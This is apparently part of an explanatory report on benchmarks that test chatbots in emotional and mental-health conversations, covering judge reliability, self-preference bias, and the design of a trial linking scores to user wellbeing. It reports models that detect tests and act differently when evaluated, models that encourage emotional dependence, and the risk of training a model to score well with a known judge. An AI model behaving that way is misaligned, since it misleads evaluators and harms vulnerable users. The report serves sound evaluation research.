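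In ImpactBench, ten of the team's own experts rated 81 percent of a sample of conversations as somewhat or very realistic, and judged that the user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71 percent. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore call the conversations stress tests and warn against using the failure rates to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. An avoidance rate of 53.1 percent doesn't mean that nearly half of all chats with these models contain a harmful reply.

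Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The ImpactBench team adjusted the simulated user's instructions to make this less likely and scanned the conversations for leaked instructions, but couldn't tell to what extent the models had recognised the test. It is also unclear whether recognising it would make their scores too high or too low. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, but ImpactBench cites evidence that some models misbehave in tests because they infer that the testers expect it.

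### Whether the model judge can be trusted

Outside experts reviewed a sample of ImpactBench's conversations, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict in 83.3 percent of cases. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.667. Together, these two figures reveal the chance agreement, c:

0.667 = (0.833 − c) / (1 − c)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − c) gives 0.667 − 0.667c = 0.833 − c, so 0.333c = 0.166 and c is about 0.50. A judge that tossed a coin would have agreed with the experts about half the time. The real judge's agreement rate was two thirds of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

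That result is respectable, but the sample is small. A majority verdict needs several reviewers, and only 36 of the conversations, covering four metrics, had more than one. If the figure comes from those 36, the judge matched the experts on 30, and its true agreement rate could plausibly be from 68 to 92 percent. The experts also disagreed with one another, especially about whether a model had helped a learner reason. Some questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful. That question is about what the metric should count, so a better judge would not settle it.

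K-Bench's judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the consensus of clinicians on 94.2 percent of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4 percent. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge applied the criteria more consistently than individual clinicians did. But the comparison favours the judge, because a consensus should contain fewer errors than one clinician's ratings. If each clinician independently gets 94.4 percent of yes-or-no items right, two of them agree on 89.4 percent (0.944² + 0.056²), but each matches a perfect consensus on 94.4 percent. On those assumptions, the judge is about as accurate as one clinician. The judge is still very useful, because no clinician could grade 25,000 conversations.

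Vowels and colleagues report how often the judge exactly matched the consensus, a percentage that doesn't correct for chance. Easy items also raise it. The judge matched the consensus on every item about supportive conversation, but on only 77.5 percent of judgements about the severity of a suicide risk.

MindEval's judge was also about as reliable as a human expert, although the experts were not very reliable. Four psychologists rated 60 conversations. When two models had talked to the same patient, the judge agreed with the psychologists' average rating on which model had done better 67 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Each psychologist agreed with the average of the other three between 59 and 68 percent of the time.

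A model judge that agrees well with experts may still give higher scores to replies in its own style, which other models from the same company often share. In ImpactBench, GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge, and GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna itself took the first two places for both desirable behaviour and harm avoidance. In K-Bench, GPT-4o simulated the patients and judged the replies. OpenAI's models took the first six places overall, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest for handling risk.

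These rankings alone aren't evidence of bias, since they may be accurate. ImpactBench also guards against bias by not telling its judge whether a behaviour counts as good or bad. But in K-Bench, OpenAI's best configuration is only 0.33 points ahead of the best from another company, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, so a slight preference could decide which company comes first. Researchers could test for bias by having judges from other companies regrade the same conversations. They could also check whether a judge's disagreements with clinicians tend to favour its own company's models.

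Most benchmarks get less scrutiny than these. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. They report that developers had statistically tested the properties of only 16.0 percent of the benchmarks and, for 21.7 percent, had not defined what they claimed to measure.

### Practice, length and averages

Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's patients, conversations and exact scoring instructions private, and publish only the method and the results. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test, which would make its score meaningless, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the cases are fair. Outside checks matter here because Kivira Health, a company that helped fund the project, employs one of the study's two leaders as its chief technology officer.

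Pombal and colleagues publish MindEval's code, prompts and human ratings, and generate new conversations for every test so that a model can't memorise the answers. But a developer could still train a model with MindEval's simulated patients and judge, much as RLVER uses SAGE. The model would then learn to score well with that judge, and new conversations with the same patients wouldn't expose the problem. ImpactBench's conversations are also public, and its developers plan to keep adding and revising metrics.

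Test length is harder to fix. If the woman who lost her job has 50 conversations with a chatbot in a month and receives 500 replies, a six-turn test is about 1 percent as long. Anderson and colleagues note that families of people whom chatbots have harmed describe weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal and lost sleep, and rarely describe a single catastrophic reply. Even K-Bench's 20 turns were sometimes too few, because when a patient revealed several risks, some conversations ended before the model could plan for the patient's safety. The scoring didn't penalise models for steps they never reached, so those skills went untested.

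An average can also hide failures in the conversations that matter most. A score of 98 over 200 conversations could mean a model lost two points in each one or failed completely in four. It helps to report results by severity, as K-Bench does. Its average fell only from 96.8 for low-risk patients to 96.4 for those in imminent danger, but 84 of the 125 configurations did worse with the second group.

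ImpactBench reports results for teenagers and adults separately. On average, models avoided harm 2.7 percentage points more often with teenagers. But they did 20 points worse with teenagers on one metric, which measures whether a model gives emotional support without signs of encouraging dependence. An overall average would have hidden this gap, but the gap amounts to only about six conversations, since each metric had about 30 per age group.

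### Tests on real conversations

Some researchers grade a chatbot's conversations with real people by the standards used for therapists. *AI Chatbots Show Promise in Therapy, But Can They Deliver Personalised Care?* (Perryman, 2026) reports on a study of 65 university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry or perfectionism. The researchers set up a chatbot to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, gave each student a 30-minute session with it, and scored the sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, a standard measure of a therapist's competence.

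The chatbot reached the minimum for adequate competence in 30 of the 65 sessions, so more than half of the students got a session below it. Its average score was slightly below that of human therapists in 18 earlier studies, and not significantly different from the average in the best of those studies. A developer who quoted only the average could call the chatbot nearly as good as a therapist. The chatbot was better at empathy and collaboration than at specific techniques or adapting therapy to the individual, which resembles the gap between support and risk exploration in K-Bench.

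This study avoids the problem of simulated users, because the students spoke for themselves. But the scale measures how well someone conducts therapy, not whether the client recovers. The comparison with human therapists is also rough, because they were treating different clients in other studies.

Companies can examine far more conversations than any research team. OpenAI and its collaborators, for example, ran automated classifiers over 3 million of them. Such classifiers are less useful for measuring rare problems. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 shows emotional reliance, and that a classifier detects 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 real cases and 999 false ones. If a new model then halved the number of real cases, total flags would fall by only about 4 percent. To measure such a change, the company would need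 people to read a sample of the flagged conversations, which raises privacy problems.

Developers also test for emotional reliance. OpenAI's October 2025 model scored above 90 percent on the company's own tests for sensitive conversations, but outside tests can give very different results. ImpactBench includes 12 metrics for harmful signs of emotional dependence, such as using pet names or claiming to understand the user uniquely. The ten models it tested avoided these signs in only 35.0 percent of conversations. The best, Claude Sonnet 5, avoided them in 59.7 percent.

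The ImpactBench and OpenAI figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models, conversations and definitions. ImpactBench's simulated users also try to provoke the fault being tested. But OpenAI's score mainly shows that the model follows the company's own definition, so an outside test is more informative if its definition of dependence is sensible.

### From scores to outcomes

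Neither of the 2026 benchmarks measures what happens to users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call their metrics behavioural proxies, and say that passing a metric for supporting users' agency doesn't show that anyone becomes more autonomous. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that K-Bench doesn't measure changes in symptoms or whether people seek help.

A model's benchmark score may predict how it affects users' wellbeing. To check, researchers would have to test several models on the benchmark, randomly assign people to use them, and see whether users of the higher-scoring models fared better. Two models are too few, because even a worthless benchmark would rank them correctly half the time. Even with ten models, the correlation between scores and wellbeing would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

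Until someone does this, high scores are best treated as a minimum requirement. A model that ignores signs of suicide risk in a simulation probably shouldn't be used with real patients, but a model that scores 98 may not help its users more than one that scores 96.

### Designing a decisive study

A trial could test whether training on emotional data improves users' wellbeing by assigning people at random to four groups.

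| Group | What participants do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally trained model | Talk about whatever is troubling them | The training under test |
| Same model without emotional training | Talk about whatever is troubling them | Shows what the emotional training contributes |
| Active control | Talk to the model without emotional training about hobbies | Shows whether discussing problems helps more than company and attention |
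| No chatbot | Carry on as usual, with access after the study | Shows whether people are better off with a chatbot at all |

The model without emotional training should also be fine-tuned, on an equal number of conversations about other things. Otherwise, as in the dispute over warmth and accuracy, nobody could tell whether the emotional content or fine-tuning itself had caused a difference. Both versions need the same name, interface, memory and safety filters, and neither the participants nor the staff should know who has which. People in the group without a chatbot will know they don't have one, and some will use ChatGPT anyway. The researchers can't reasonably forbid that, but they should ask about it, since outside use would make the effect of the study's chatbot look smaller.

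Before the trial starts, the researchers should name one main outcome and one time to measure it, such as life satisfaction after three months. If they use ten questionnaires and name no main outcome, at least one is quite likely to show a difference by chance. They could also measure mood after conversations, depression and time spent with other people, because a chatbot might improve one and worsen another. A survey after a year would show whether any benefit lasted. They should follow up everyone they assigned, including those who stopped using the chatbot, because people who stop may be the ones it didn't help.

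The size of the trial depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison between two groups:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5 percent, the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size, and the 2 accounts for chance variation in both groups. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. For 0.05, it gives about 6,270, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

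An effect of 0.1 is small. It would be about 0.6 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot trial, where individual changes in depression scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points. Few users would notice it, but it could be worthwhile in a cheap service with millions of users. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warmth on emotional health that large, so a smaller trial might miss any effect of emotional training.

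Four groups of 1,570 require about 6,280 people. If 30 percent don't answer the final survey, the researchers would have to recruit almost 9,000, and the missing answers could still bias the result. Adjusting for each person's starting score would reduce the number needed. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.5, the adjustment removes a quarter of the variance in final scores, and about 1,180 complete responses per group would be enough.

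The average effect might also hide opposite effects on different people. Suppose half of the participants are lonely, and the researchers want to know whether they benefit less than the others. To detect a difference of 0.1 between the effects in the two halves, the researchers would need four times as many people, or about 6,270 per group. It would be cheaper to recruit more of the people most likely to be harmed and to report their results separately, whatever the average shows.

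An independent committee should monitor the trial for harm and have the power to stop it. Staff should step in when a participant is in danger, as Therabot's team did, and follow the same rules in every group. The researchers should include each intervention in the trial's results, because quick help from staff could make a dangerous chatbot look safe.

Even a trial of this size could miss rare harms. If none of 1,570 users of the emotionally trained model came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 520. At that rate, almost a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be seriously harmed. Developers would therefore have to keep looking for serious harm after release, and give users and their families an easy way to report it.
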